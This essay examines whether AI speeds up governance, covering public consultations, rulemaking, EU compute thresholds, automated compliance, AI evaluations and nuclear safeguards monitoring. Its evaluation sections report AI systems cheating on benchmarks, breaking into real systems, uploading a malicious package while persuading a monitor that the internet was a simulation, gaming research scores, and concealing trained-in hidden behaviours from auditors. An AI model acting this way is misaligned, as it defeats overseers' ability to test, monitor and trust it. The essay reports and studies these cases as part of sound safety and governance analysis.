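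The UK government also projects that Consult could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year. Spread over 600 consultations, that is 125 working days of work each, which would take a team of ten two and a half weeks. Saving a lot of labour can therefore make the analysis finish only slightly sooner. The government first tested Consult on a live consultation in February 2025 and has since tried it on several others to prepare for a wider rollout.

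AI assistance helps less with small consultations. When a call for evidence on digital inclusion drew 800 responses, the software identified the main themes sooner, but whoever wrote the full report still had to read every response.

AI also makes it easier to respond to consultations. Stokel-Walker quotes Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, who points to an existing AI tool for objecting to UK planning applications and worries that machine-written submissions could flood consultations. In a 2019 experiment, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on an Idaho plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, and submitted them through a federal website. They made up more than half of the comments on the plan, and people in a follow-up test did no better than chance at telling them from human comments.

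A large volume of public comments does not necessarily slow an agency down. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on the 2017 US repeal of net neutrality were fake, most of them produced without advanced AI. The Federal Communications Commission still voted for the repeal seven months after proposing it. Software that groups similar submissions can help agencies handle more comments, and the Italian Senate already uses AI to cluster amendments and spot possible filibusters.

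Long, distinct and technically detailed comments are a greater burden, because US agencies must answer significant points or risk losing in court. A company could use AI to raise hundreds of such points about a single rule. The regulator's AI could draft the replies, but someone would have to decide which objections have merit. Floods of comments also distort the counts the British tools produce, since a theme's frequency means little if one sender wrote a third of the responses. Schmitz proposes limiting each citizen to one submission, which would require identity checks rather than faster analysis.

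### Whether drafting is the bottleneck

Schneier's objection to the Emirati plan is that "drafting is rarely the bottleneck" in passing new law. He argues that people take much longer to amend a text, trade concessions and agree on its content, even within a small ruling elite.

Waits limit how much the American targets can speed up rulemaking. Suppose the Department of Transportation used to need 12 months to prepare a draft (an invented figure), and leave out the time it needs to answer comments. With nine months of waits, the rule took 21 months. If the department meets its 30-day target, drafting becomes 12 times as fast, but the rule still takes ten months, a speed-up factor of 2.1. By Amdahl's law, even instant drafting would raise the factor only to 2.3.

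The water review's call for evidence was open for eight weeks, from 27 February to 23 April 2025, and the Independent Water Commission published its summary of the responses on 21 July, almost 13 weeks after the call closed. Consult's two hours and the experts' 22 hours were a very small part of that time. The Department for Transport says that manual sorting can take months, so the software may well have prevented a long delay. If sorting by hand would have added three months, the software made the process from the opening of the call to publication about 1.6 times as fast. Publication was also an early stage, because the Commission made only recommendations, and the British and Welsh governments then had to respond and consult again on proposals, including possible legislation.

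Schneier's objection therefore holds for major legislation, but in large consultations the bottleneck can be reading, which AI has made much faster. Drafting can also be most of the work when nobody disagrees. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on replacing water meters that ChatGPT had written for one of its members. Ohio's project also suits AI, because deleting obsolete text from thousands of rules requires a lot of reading and probably little argument about each rule.

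AI could even lengthen the later steps. Schneier expects it to make law more complex, with separate provisions for dozens or thousands of special cases, and warns that lobbyists could hide loopholes among them. Legislators could receive a draft in 20 minutes but would then have far more to read and negotiate. AI tools could help them find the loopholes, but legislators would still have to decide which special cases to keep.

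### Rules that fail in court

Drafting a rule with AI may save no time if a court strikes the rule down. American judges can set aside a regulation as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency did not follow the required procedures or reason its way to a decision. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks careless use of AI exposes agencies to this risk. ProPublica found meeting notes in which Zerzan said the department wants rules that are "good enough", a remark that would help anyone who sued.

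Neither Wallach nor ProPublica cites a regulation that a court has struck down because AI drafted it, so the size of the risk is unknown. Suppose a failed rule causes a three-year delay, counting the lawsuit and the second attempt. If AI saves 11 months of drafting, as in the invented example, the average gain disappears only when AI drafting raises the chance of failure by about 31 percentage points. If it saves three months, an increase of about eight points is enough. Agencies that save a lot of drafting time can therefore lose some extra lawsuits and still finish rules sooner on average. But delay is not the only harm when a rule covers aircraft or gas pipelines, since a mistake can injure people before a court reviews the rule.

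### Revising the EU's compute threshold

Thresholds need revising more often than most laws, and the procedure for changing them can be much shorter. Article 51 of the AI Act lets the European Commission change the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations by a delegated act, using powers given to it by the legislature. Parliament and the Council of member states do not have to vote for the change, but either can block it.

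| Step | Who acts | Time | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing that the number no longer fits | The Commission's AI Office, with advice from independent scientists | No set length | Yes |
| Consulting national experts | Commission and member states | No set length | Preparation only |
| Inviting public feedback on the draft | Commission | Normally four weeks | Only the reading of replies |
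| Adopting the act | Commission | No set length | Drafting and translation |
| Waiting for objections | Parliament and Council | Three months, or six if either asks for more time | No |
| Publishing the act and bringing it into force | Commission | Normally 20 days after publication | No |

The fixed waiting periods total about four and a half months, or seven and a half if Parliament or the Council extends the objection period. The objection period ends early if both tell the Commission that they will not object.

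AI is fairly well suited to the technical work. Software could estimate the training compute of each known model, compare it with test results, and list which developers each possible threshold would cover. Choosing the threshold is harder. More efficient algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But growing budgets also push more models above the threshold, so the Commission would have reason to raise it if it wants to cover only the most advanced. O'Keefe and Frazier add that reasoning models have complicated the link between training compute and ability, so the Commission might decide it needs a different measure. AI can work out the consequences of each option, but officials must decide how many companies should carry the extra duties.

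If analysis, expert meetings and drafting took the Commission eight months, an invented figure, the fixed waits would bring the whole revision to 12.5 months. If AI made this preparation four times as fast, the total would fall to 6.5 months, a speed-up factor of 1.9. That would nearly match a doubling in the pace of AI development, which is roughly the upper estimate of AI's present effect. If AI only halved the preparation time, the factor would be about 1.5 and the Commission would fall further behind. No one has measured a fourfold gain on work of this kind, and the Department for Transport's estimate of 2 to 3.3 is for a more routine task.

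In urgent cases, the Commission can act more quickly by designating a single model as posing systemic risk, even if the model falls below the threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, without a three-month wait for objections. If a small but dangerous model appeared, the Commission could designate it first and revise the threshold later.

Legislators elsewhere have also tried to make thresholds easier to revise. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency change the bill's compute threshold starting in 2027 and would have adjusted its separate $100 million cost threshold for inflation. Provisions like these can save more time than faster drafting because they allow thresholds to change without new legislation.

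### Automated compliance and automatability triggers

AI can also help companies comply with the rules. O'Keefe and Frazier predict that AI systems will do much of this work cheaply and on their own, which they call "automated compliance." A developer's AI could run required safety tests, compile transparency reports, watch for security incidents and track changes in the law.

Ohm (2025) makes a more sweeping version of the argument in *Toward Compliance Zero*, predicting that compliance costs will fall so close to zero that people debating new regulation can disregard them. He reviews the obligations in the EU's AI Act and argues that AI can already automate each of them at least partly, since most call for documentation, record-keeping and reports. He counts only the cost of this kind of work, not the losses when a law bans a product or forces a company to redesign it. He also accepts that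 AI cannot fully automate duties that require people to deal with one another, such as scrutiny by a company's board or consultation with the public.

O'Keefe and Frazier expect the remaining compliance costs to be larger than Ohm does. AI agents cannot guard a data centre, some safety tests need human testers, and software cannot shorten a mandatory six-month wait before a model's release. They also think Ohm largely neglects a problem of timing. Compliance is not yet cheap, so legislators must decide whether to regulate before it is.

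Their solution is an "automatability trigger", a clause that keeps a rule dormant until AI can do most of the compliance work. They illustrate it with an imaginary law against exporting the weights (the learned numerical values) of certain AI models without permission. The law would cover models that took more than $10 million of computing to train and that would raise an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50%, or halve the cost of doing so. It would take effect one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test met these conditions:

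- it can determine whether the law covers a given model;
- it wrongly flags no more than 1% of the models that the law does not cover and misses no more than 1% of those it does;
- every affected company can buy it on fair terms for at most $10,000 per model;
- it produces a summary that people can easily review.

The human review matters because most of the models a test flags may be harmless. To use placeholder numbers, if one model in 1,000 were dangerous, a test with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about ten harmless models for each dangerous one.

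O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge several weaknesses in the idea. The dangerous ability could arrive before the automated test, and the trigger would then delay the rule until after it was needed. Regulators might struggle to measure how much an AI tool saves the companies that use it. Someone could misuse the test by training a model to score as highly as possible on the ability to make pathogens. The Secretary's finding would also add another official decision, which companies could presumably contest.

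The technology is also less mature than Ohm's essay suggests. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, agree that software will eventually have to handle compliance with AI rules, because AI systems change too quickly for manual audits. But they observe that researchers have not yet specified how such software should behave or how to benchmark it, so they propose design goals and a test dataset. It also remains difficult to confirm that information from outside suppliers, such as a description of training data, is true, and automated reports based on false information would be worthless.

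If automated compliance works, it could bring rules into force earlier, although analysis, negotiation and approval would take as long as before. Lower compliance costs weaken a common objection to regulating early, so legislators might start sooner. They could also give companies less time to prepare, which the AI Act's 24 months of waiting periods were partly meant to provide. With a trigger, a legislature could finish its debates and votes years ahead and leave only the Secretary's finding for later.

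When such a rule could take effect would then depend on progress in testing. For the pathogen law in O'Keefe and Frazier's example, the automated test would have to replace evaluations that still rely heavily on human experts.

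## Testing AI systems with the help of AI

The symmetry argument should be strongest for evaluation, because evaluators write code, run models and study the results, much as AI researchers do, and can start without parliamentary approval. AI already does some of this work far faster than people can. Other parts still depend on people. One of them, measuring how long skilled humans take on the tasks given to models, gets slower as models improve.

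### The steps of an evaluation

| Step | The work | Can AI speed it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the risk | Deciding which ability or behaviour matters | Little so far |
| Building tasks | Writing problems, test software and scoring rules | Partly, but people must check the results |
| Measuring human performance | Timing skilled people on the same tasks | No, except by replacing the measurement with an estimate |
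| Running the model | Letting the model attempt each task several times | Yes |
| Grading | Scoring the attempts and looking for cheating | Yes, with human checks |
| Interpreting | Working out what the scores imply about real use | Little so far |
| Reporting | Writing up the results and clearing confidential details with the developer | Drafting only |

A time-horizon measurement takes one to two weeks, but the runs should take only about a day. Before them, METR's staff have to try the model on a small set of practice tasks and choose the software that gives it tools. Afterwards, they search for cheating, and language models already help with this. Faster models would therefore barely shorten the total, but AI that could repair faulty tasks or review suspected cheating reliably would shorten it a lot.

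The first two steps are harder to automate, as METR found when it asked models to design evaluations. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, is harder to use when success is not clearly defined, and no computer can check whether a new test measures the right risk.

The last two steps can also be slow. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR's estimate of the speed-up in the company's progress still ranged from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's (2026) report on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

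### Automated auditing

AI now does more of the work of auditing how models behave. In Petri, a widely used auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, an auditor model takes a short description of a situation to explore and invents the details. It then plays the user and simulates any software the tested model tries to use, and another model scores the transcript. In the first trial, Anthropic ran 111 instructions on 14 leading models and observed deception, cooperation with human misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios three months after the tool's release, and Meridian Labs, a non-profit, has since taken over development from Anthropic.

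Developers now publish such results alongside their models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, covers four behaviours in 16 scenarios. Its auditor simulated every tool and service for up to 60 turns, so testers did not have to build each environment by hand. The auditor could also go back and try a different approach.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests how often automated audits find what is wrong with a model. Its 56 test models each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or holding a secret political loyalty, and were trained not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator could use only ordinary chat, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, in which a second model writes many varied openings for the tested model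 to continue, the rate rose to 58%.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the test models. The best tool reached 86.6% on one group that learned its behaviour from written descriptions. Most of its advantage disappeared on models that learned from examples and were then trained more strictly not to confess. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a stronger one might do better.

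At these rates, a clean audit is weak reassurance. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden behaviour and the audit never raises a false alarm. With a 58% detection rate, the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour after a clean result is

P = (0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5%, which is less than half the original 10% but far from zero. With ordinary chat alone it would be 6.7%.

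AI's advantage is clearest in reading large amounts of text. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each would have needed about 74 years of full-time work. Claude found no further incidents as serious as the four. An earlier, more hurried AI search had missed a group of transcripts that included the fourth incident, and staff found them only while preparing material for METR.

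### Automated alignment researchers

Faults found in an audit still have to be fixed. Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) whether models that help develop their successors can help in the same way with alignment research, the work of making AI behave as people intend. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards).

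For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature and proposed ways to retrain a small open model. Each proposal got about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor and a score on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They could not use test data or copy answers from a stronger model, and a method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the small model's general abilities. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap to perfection that the method closed:

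closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. For all ten failures, the leading methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human method for all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average. Five agents at $4 an hour cost about $128 over that time, not counting the hardware, while one researcher at $150 an hour cost up to $1,200. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and six researchers' methods closed 20%.

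Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison between the agents and the human researchers, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas before submitting them. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea scored above zero while preserving general abilities. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours to outscore the human ideas. Chen and colleagues think the result supports a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine those methods.

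In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit, so the 65% figure may overstate the improvement.

The study is good evidence that AI can speed up safety work where a reliable test already exists, but without a benchmark the agents have nothing to optimise. Chen and colleagues also expect slower progress on failures that appear only after days of autonomous work, because each experiment then takes much longer. They warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. If so, AI would speed up both kinds of research, but alignment would fall further behind capabilities.

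### Tests that models have outgrown

METR struggled in 2026 to keep its task suite hard enough to measure the models. To estimate a time horizon, evaluators need tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it solves, because without failures the estimate has no upper bound. In January, METR raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, METR (2026) described the larger suite as "nearly saturated" in a progress report. Only five of its 228 tasks took 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR added much longer tasks in November.

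GPT-5.6 Sol also cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its standard software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of its horizon depends on how one scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
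| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It instead relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Running the tests faster would not have helped much, because evaluators would still have had to decide whether the skill a model shows in finding a way round a task is the skill they want to measure.

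Other benchmarks contained many faulty problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. It examined 138 that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole set, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores, while the flawed tests would lower them. Epoch AI's June 2026 revision of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. A regulator who had tied a legal threshold to either benchmark would have had to revise the threshold too.

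### The cost of human baselines

Longer tasks are expensive because someone has to time people doing them. Suppose the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months. After a year it reaches 128 hours. If evaluators want 20 tasks of that length and three people's times for each, they need

20 × 3 × 128 = 7,680 hours

or nearly four years of full-time work for one person. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, it would cost about $1.15 million. METR averages only successful attempts, so the real number would be higher. If a third of the attempts failed after taking just as long, the evaluators would need 11,520 hours.

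With enough money, they could hire 60 people at once and finish in a little over three weeks. But each attempt can't be split among several people, and it takes twice as long whenever the horizon doubles. After two years, a task at the horizon would take a person 1,024 hours, or about six months at 40 hours a week, and the horizon would double again before anyone finished. AI assistance cannot shorten the attempts, because their purpose is to measure how long people take without it.

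Human completion times also depend on who is timed. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its authors' peers. A larger sample would answer part of this objection but would cost even more.

Evaluators can use substitutes, such as the expert estimates METR already relies on for some tasks. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a newer approach that compares what people and AI agents must spend to achieve the same improvement. METR applied it to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind each past improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, but METR calls the figure very uncertain. The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed.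 People may misremember that time, and a record of successful improvements leaves it out.

Another substitute is to infer horizons from a capability index. Among the models METR has measured, about five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of the horizon at an 80% success rate. This method requires no new measurements of how long people take, but it assumes that the relationship still holds. Naam calculates that horizons estimated this way are 33 times as long as the tasks that AI completes at the same success rate inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Company records describe real work better, but the company chooses the tasks and outsiders cannot repeat the test.

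### Graders related to the tested model

AI graders save the most human time when nobody rereads the transcripts, but then no human catches the graders' mistakes. Suppose two graders each miss 10% of violations. Together they miss only 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same violations. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so a grader related to the tested model is more likely to overlook what that model overlooks or accept the same bad reasoning.

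Anthropic found an example of the last problem when it checked whether new monitors would have caught its incidents. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while repeatedly describing the real internet as a simulation. A monitor that read the model's reasoning accepted this description and would have missed the incident. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, would have caught it.

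In the study by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and reviewed suspected cheating. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the 39 involved rerunning an unchanged method to get a lucky score. The reviewer was the same model as the researcher and may have missed cheating that the researcher concealed, so the true rate could be higher. Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, but that later agents might.

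Evaluators can reduce the problem by using a grader from another developer. They can also have people read a random sample of transcripts, including some the grader passed, to estimate how many violations it misses. Unless violations are very rare, a few hundred transcripts can give a useful estimate even when the grader has read millions, so this check need not use up the time the grader saves.

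### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

Automated tests let testers run enough trials to look for rarer failures. If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. A model used a million times a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. AI makes it easier to increase n, but the formula also assumes that the trials resemble actual use, and running more trials of the same kind does not make them more representative.

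AI-run tests may give false results, partly because models can recognise a test and behave differently. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a finding that transcripts from Petri, a tool that uses an AI auditor to test models, were less realistic than matching transcripts from real use in 95% of comparisons. The paper describes two remedies. In one, a copy of the tested model compares the auditor's possible next moves and picks the one that looks most like real use. In the other, the audit runs inside the same software that surrounds the model in practice.

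Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code, and the share of comparisons in which the audit seemed more realistic than real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. An audit indistinguishable from real use would score 50%. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, so the less realistic audits had probably not missed much of it, though a model better at concealment might respond differently.

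Another reason is that testers do not think of every situation. Anthropic writes that its testing before release "did not warn us" of misconduct as severe as what happened in its incidents. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. When Anthropic built one, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The test was easy to run, but nobody thought of it until after a real incident.

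### Whether behavioural tests can support the claims governments want

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that better tests of this kind will not be enough. A test can show that a model has an ability, but not that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one throughout the test produces the same results as a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks and describe an "audit gap" between the access to a model needed to produce the evidence these documents require and the access that independent testers get. They found this gap for at least some of the claims in all seven documents they examined most closely.

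Their account of what governments demand is less well supported than their point about testing. They checked only four of the 21 instruments against the original legal text, and they accept that a company can often satisfy a law with its own documents. They note that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, relies on disclosure, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 would have required outside checks.

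Defenders of behavioural testing reply that regulators rarely need proof. Aviation and medical-device regulators accept structured safety arguments that combine test results with estimates of the remaining risk, and AI regulators could do the same. Seth and Sankarapu agree for properties such as bias, robustness and specific abilities, but not for hidden objectives, because engineers understand fairly well how and under what conditions aircraft fail, and nobody has comparable knowledge of advanced AI.

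*AuditBench* gives the defenders some support. Its investigator identified a hidden behaviour in more than a third of runs through conversation alone, so a model that is concealing something does not always produce the same record as one that isn't. But researchers had planted those behaviours in fairly weak models, and stricter training in concealment made them harder to find. A regulator can reasonably be somewhat more confident after a clean audit, as in the calculation above, but the audit does not prove that the model has no hidden behaviours.

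Others would avoid the question by designing safeguards that limit the harm a model can do, whatever its objectives are. Testers would then need to show that the safeguards work, which they can do by attacking them. Seth and Sankarapu consider this approach complementary, since it limits risk only while the safeguards hold.

Their own proposal is to add evidence from inside the model, for instance from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1%. They propose a pilot in which an independent tester tries to reproduce such results on secure hardware, against pass marks set in advance, and publishes the outcome either way. By 2028, they suggest, an audit could produce a machine-readable certificate for the EU's AI Act in 72 hours, less time than one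 of METR's time-horizon measurements takes now.

The technology is not ready for that on the largest models, and developers could train a model to satisfy the probe without making it safer. In *AuditBench*, tools that read a model's internal activity helped the investigator less than the best questioning tools. Seth and Sankarapu accept that their approach could give the same false assurance in a more technical form. They say that if the pilot fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

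## Monitoring compliance with treaties

Evaluators usually test a model that its developer has agreed to hand over. Treaty inspectors often have to find out whether a state is hiding something, and that state decides who may enter its territory. AI speeds up one of the inspectors' four tasks far more than the others.

| Task | Example from nuclear inspections | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
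| Collecting data | Recording camera footage, buying satellite images, receiving operators' accounts of their material | Equipment on site and the state's consent to it |
| Reviewing data | Finding the moments in the footage when someone moved nuclear material | Inspectors' time, which AI can save |
| Gaining access | Entering a plant to count items, take measurements and collect samples | The state's permission and the safety of the site |
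| Reaching a finding | Concluding, in terms other states accept, that a country has not diverted material | Inspectors' judgment, the state's replies and votes by other governments |

The symmetry argument's second premise is that governance consists largely of the kind of work AI can do. That describes the review of data well, but how much it helps with monitoring a treaty depends on how much of the delay comes from the other three tasks.

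### Surveillance footage in nuclear safeguards

"Safeguards" are checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states in June 2025, according to its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Inspectors from Euratom, the EU's nuclear authority, do similar work inside the EU. Cameras record activity at a plant between visits, and inspectors later look through thousands of hours of footage, most of it irrelevant.

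The best measured gain comes from the Next Generation Model Trainer, a tool that the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, developed with Euratom's inspectors. The centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the tool cut the number of events inspectors had to examine by hand from 700 in a six-month period to 11. Euratom's inspectors are now introducing it across the EU.

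Nuclear facilities differ so much that each surveillance review task needs its own machine learning model, according to *Interactive Deep Model Tuning for Surveillance Review* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez Belenguer et al., 2023). Labelling a large set of training images for every model would take too much effort, and the footage is too sensitive to send to contractors. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer et al., 2026) describes a design that avoids most of that labelling. A large vision model, already trained on other images, turns each frame into a list of numbers that represents what the frame shows. A much smaller classifier uses those numbers to sort frames into relevant and irrelevant. Inspectors train a new classifier for each camera and area of interest and leave the large model unchanged.

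They do this through "active learning". The software picks the frames whose labels would improve it most, usually those it classifies with the least confidence, and the inspector marks each one as relevant or not. The software then copies each label to similar frames. To keep a wrong label from spreading, the method in *Active learning for image retrieval via visual similarity metrics and semantic features* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2024) compares both the frames' appearance and the large model's numbers. Training for one camera took minutes. In three test cases from a nuclear facility, the method had high precision (most of the frames it flagged were relevant) and high recall (it flagged most of the relevant frames).

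Casado-Coscolla and colleagues then ran a validation campaign at the nuclear inspectorates. The Joint Research Centre says the tool still spots everything that matters, but gives no miss rate and does not say how many relevant events the footage contained. The six-month example is too small to show whether that is true. Even if all 11 remaining events were relevant and the tool missed none, the true miss rate could be as high as 24% at the 95% confidence level. The full validation probably covered more events.

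The IAEA has built a similar system to track casks of spent fuel from cooling ponds to dry storage at CANDU reactors (a Canadian design), which is a particularly tedious job. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) reports that it was far more accurate in tests than the motion detection inspectors usually use. The software can fill in a draft report with the events it finds, which inspectors then check and interpret. Models that handle text and images together may need less preparation. Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues used such models in a training exercise, described in *FatCat* (2026). Their software processed the images overnight, and they presented the results on the last day.

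AI also helps the agency's analysts with satellite images and public documents. Parada, Martindale and colleagues (2024) report in *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* that the agency acquired 1,768 satellite images in 2023, up from 556 in 2017. They warn that a state could use AI to forge such images, to hide its own activities or to incriminate another state. Analysts will spend some of the time that AI saves on handling the growing volume of data and checking for forgeries.

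The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a summary of a January 2025 workshop, says AI has improved the review of footage and public information but rules out using it to replace inspectors or recommend safeguards conclusions. It lists problems including false answers from language models, decisions that nobody can fully explain, and biased training data. Better models could reduce all of these, which may weaken the technical case for human control, but the summary also treats human control as a requirement of safeguards in its own right.

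### From faster review to a faster inspection

Checking a million events at one minute each would take one inspector 16,667 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. If software dismissed 98% of them, checking the remaining 20,000 would take 333 hours, or about eight weeks, which is a fiftyfold gain. If the remaining events were the difficult ones and took five minutes each, they would take 1,667 hours, and the gain would be tenfold.

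Using AI to review footage faster shortens a whole inspection much less than it shortens the review. Suppose an inspectorate needs 30 days to review its footage, 60 days to arrange and carry out a visit, and 90 days to weigh the evidence, hear the state's explanation and reach a finding. Making the review fifty times faster would cut it from 30 days to about 14 hours, but the total would only fall from 180 days to a little under 151, making the inspection about 1.2 times as fast. Instant review would save only another 14 hours.

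These numbers are invented, and they leave out how much earlier AI could detect an event. If inspectors review footage every six months, an average of three months passes before anyone sees the event. The system that Thomas and colleagues describe can analyse footage automatically as cameras transmit it, so it could flag the event within a day or so where a state allows remote transmission. The IAEA classes a route to a weapon as "near term" if a state could complete it in two years or less, and three extra months of warning is a useful share of that time. With AI, an investigation can therefore start much earlier, even if it takes about as long as before.

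### False alarms and missed violations

Violations are rare, so even an accurate tool produces far more false alarms than correct detections. If 20 of a million events are violations, software that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless events would find 19 violations and raise about 20,000 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 19 | 1 | 20 |
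| Harmless events | about 20,000 | about 980,000 | 999,980 |

Only about one flag in 1,050 points to a real violation, so a government that made an accusation over every flag would be wrong about a thousand times for each time it was right. The flags are useful only because a person can dismiss most of them in a minute, often by comparing them with what the operator has declared. For example, a flag about a cask's movement can be dismissed if the operator had said the cask would move that day.

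The single missed violation is harder to deal with, because it is among 980,000 events that nobody will look at. Random checks work for AI graders but fail for events this rare, since a random sample of 1,000 dismissed events would have about one chance in a thousand of including the violation. Inspectors would do better to stage events, for example by having an operator move an empty cask, and count how many the software flags. If it flags all of 300 staged events, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar events.

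A state that wants to divert material will try not to produce events like those staged for the test. It could use a different container, block the camera or work out of its view. The real miss rate is therefore at least as high as the one measured on staged events. The inspectorate still needs seals, measurements and visits that do not depend on the same footage.

### Iran and the limits of data

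Inspectors have had no access to the Iranian nuclear sites that Israel and the United States struck in June 2025. The IAEA (2026) reported the following June that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" (an unbroken record of where declared material is) for stocks that include 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

*IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) cites a Reuters report that satellites have recorded vehicles near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stores uranium. Diplomats suspect that the same tunnels contain an enrichment plant. Iran told the IAEA about the plant the day before a scheduled inspection, but the bombing began on the day of the inspection, and no inspector has ever seen the plant. AI could find every vehicle in the satellite images within minutes, but it could not tell what was inside the vehicles or the tunnels.

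Agreeing on what to conclude has also taken a long time. The agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025 and reported it to the UN Security Council in September 2026, 15 months later. In November 2026 the agency said it could not conclude that all declared material had stayed in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The governments on its board still disagree about who is to blame, and analysing the data faster could not resolve that dispute. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports that the United States, France, Germany and Britain accused Iran of withholding information and access. Iran, Russia and China replied that full inspections would depend on an end to attacks and threats against Iran.

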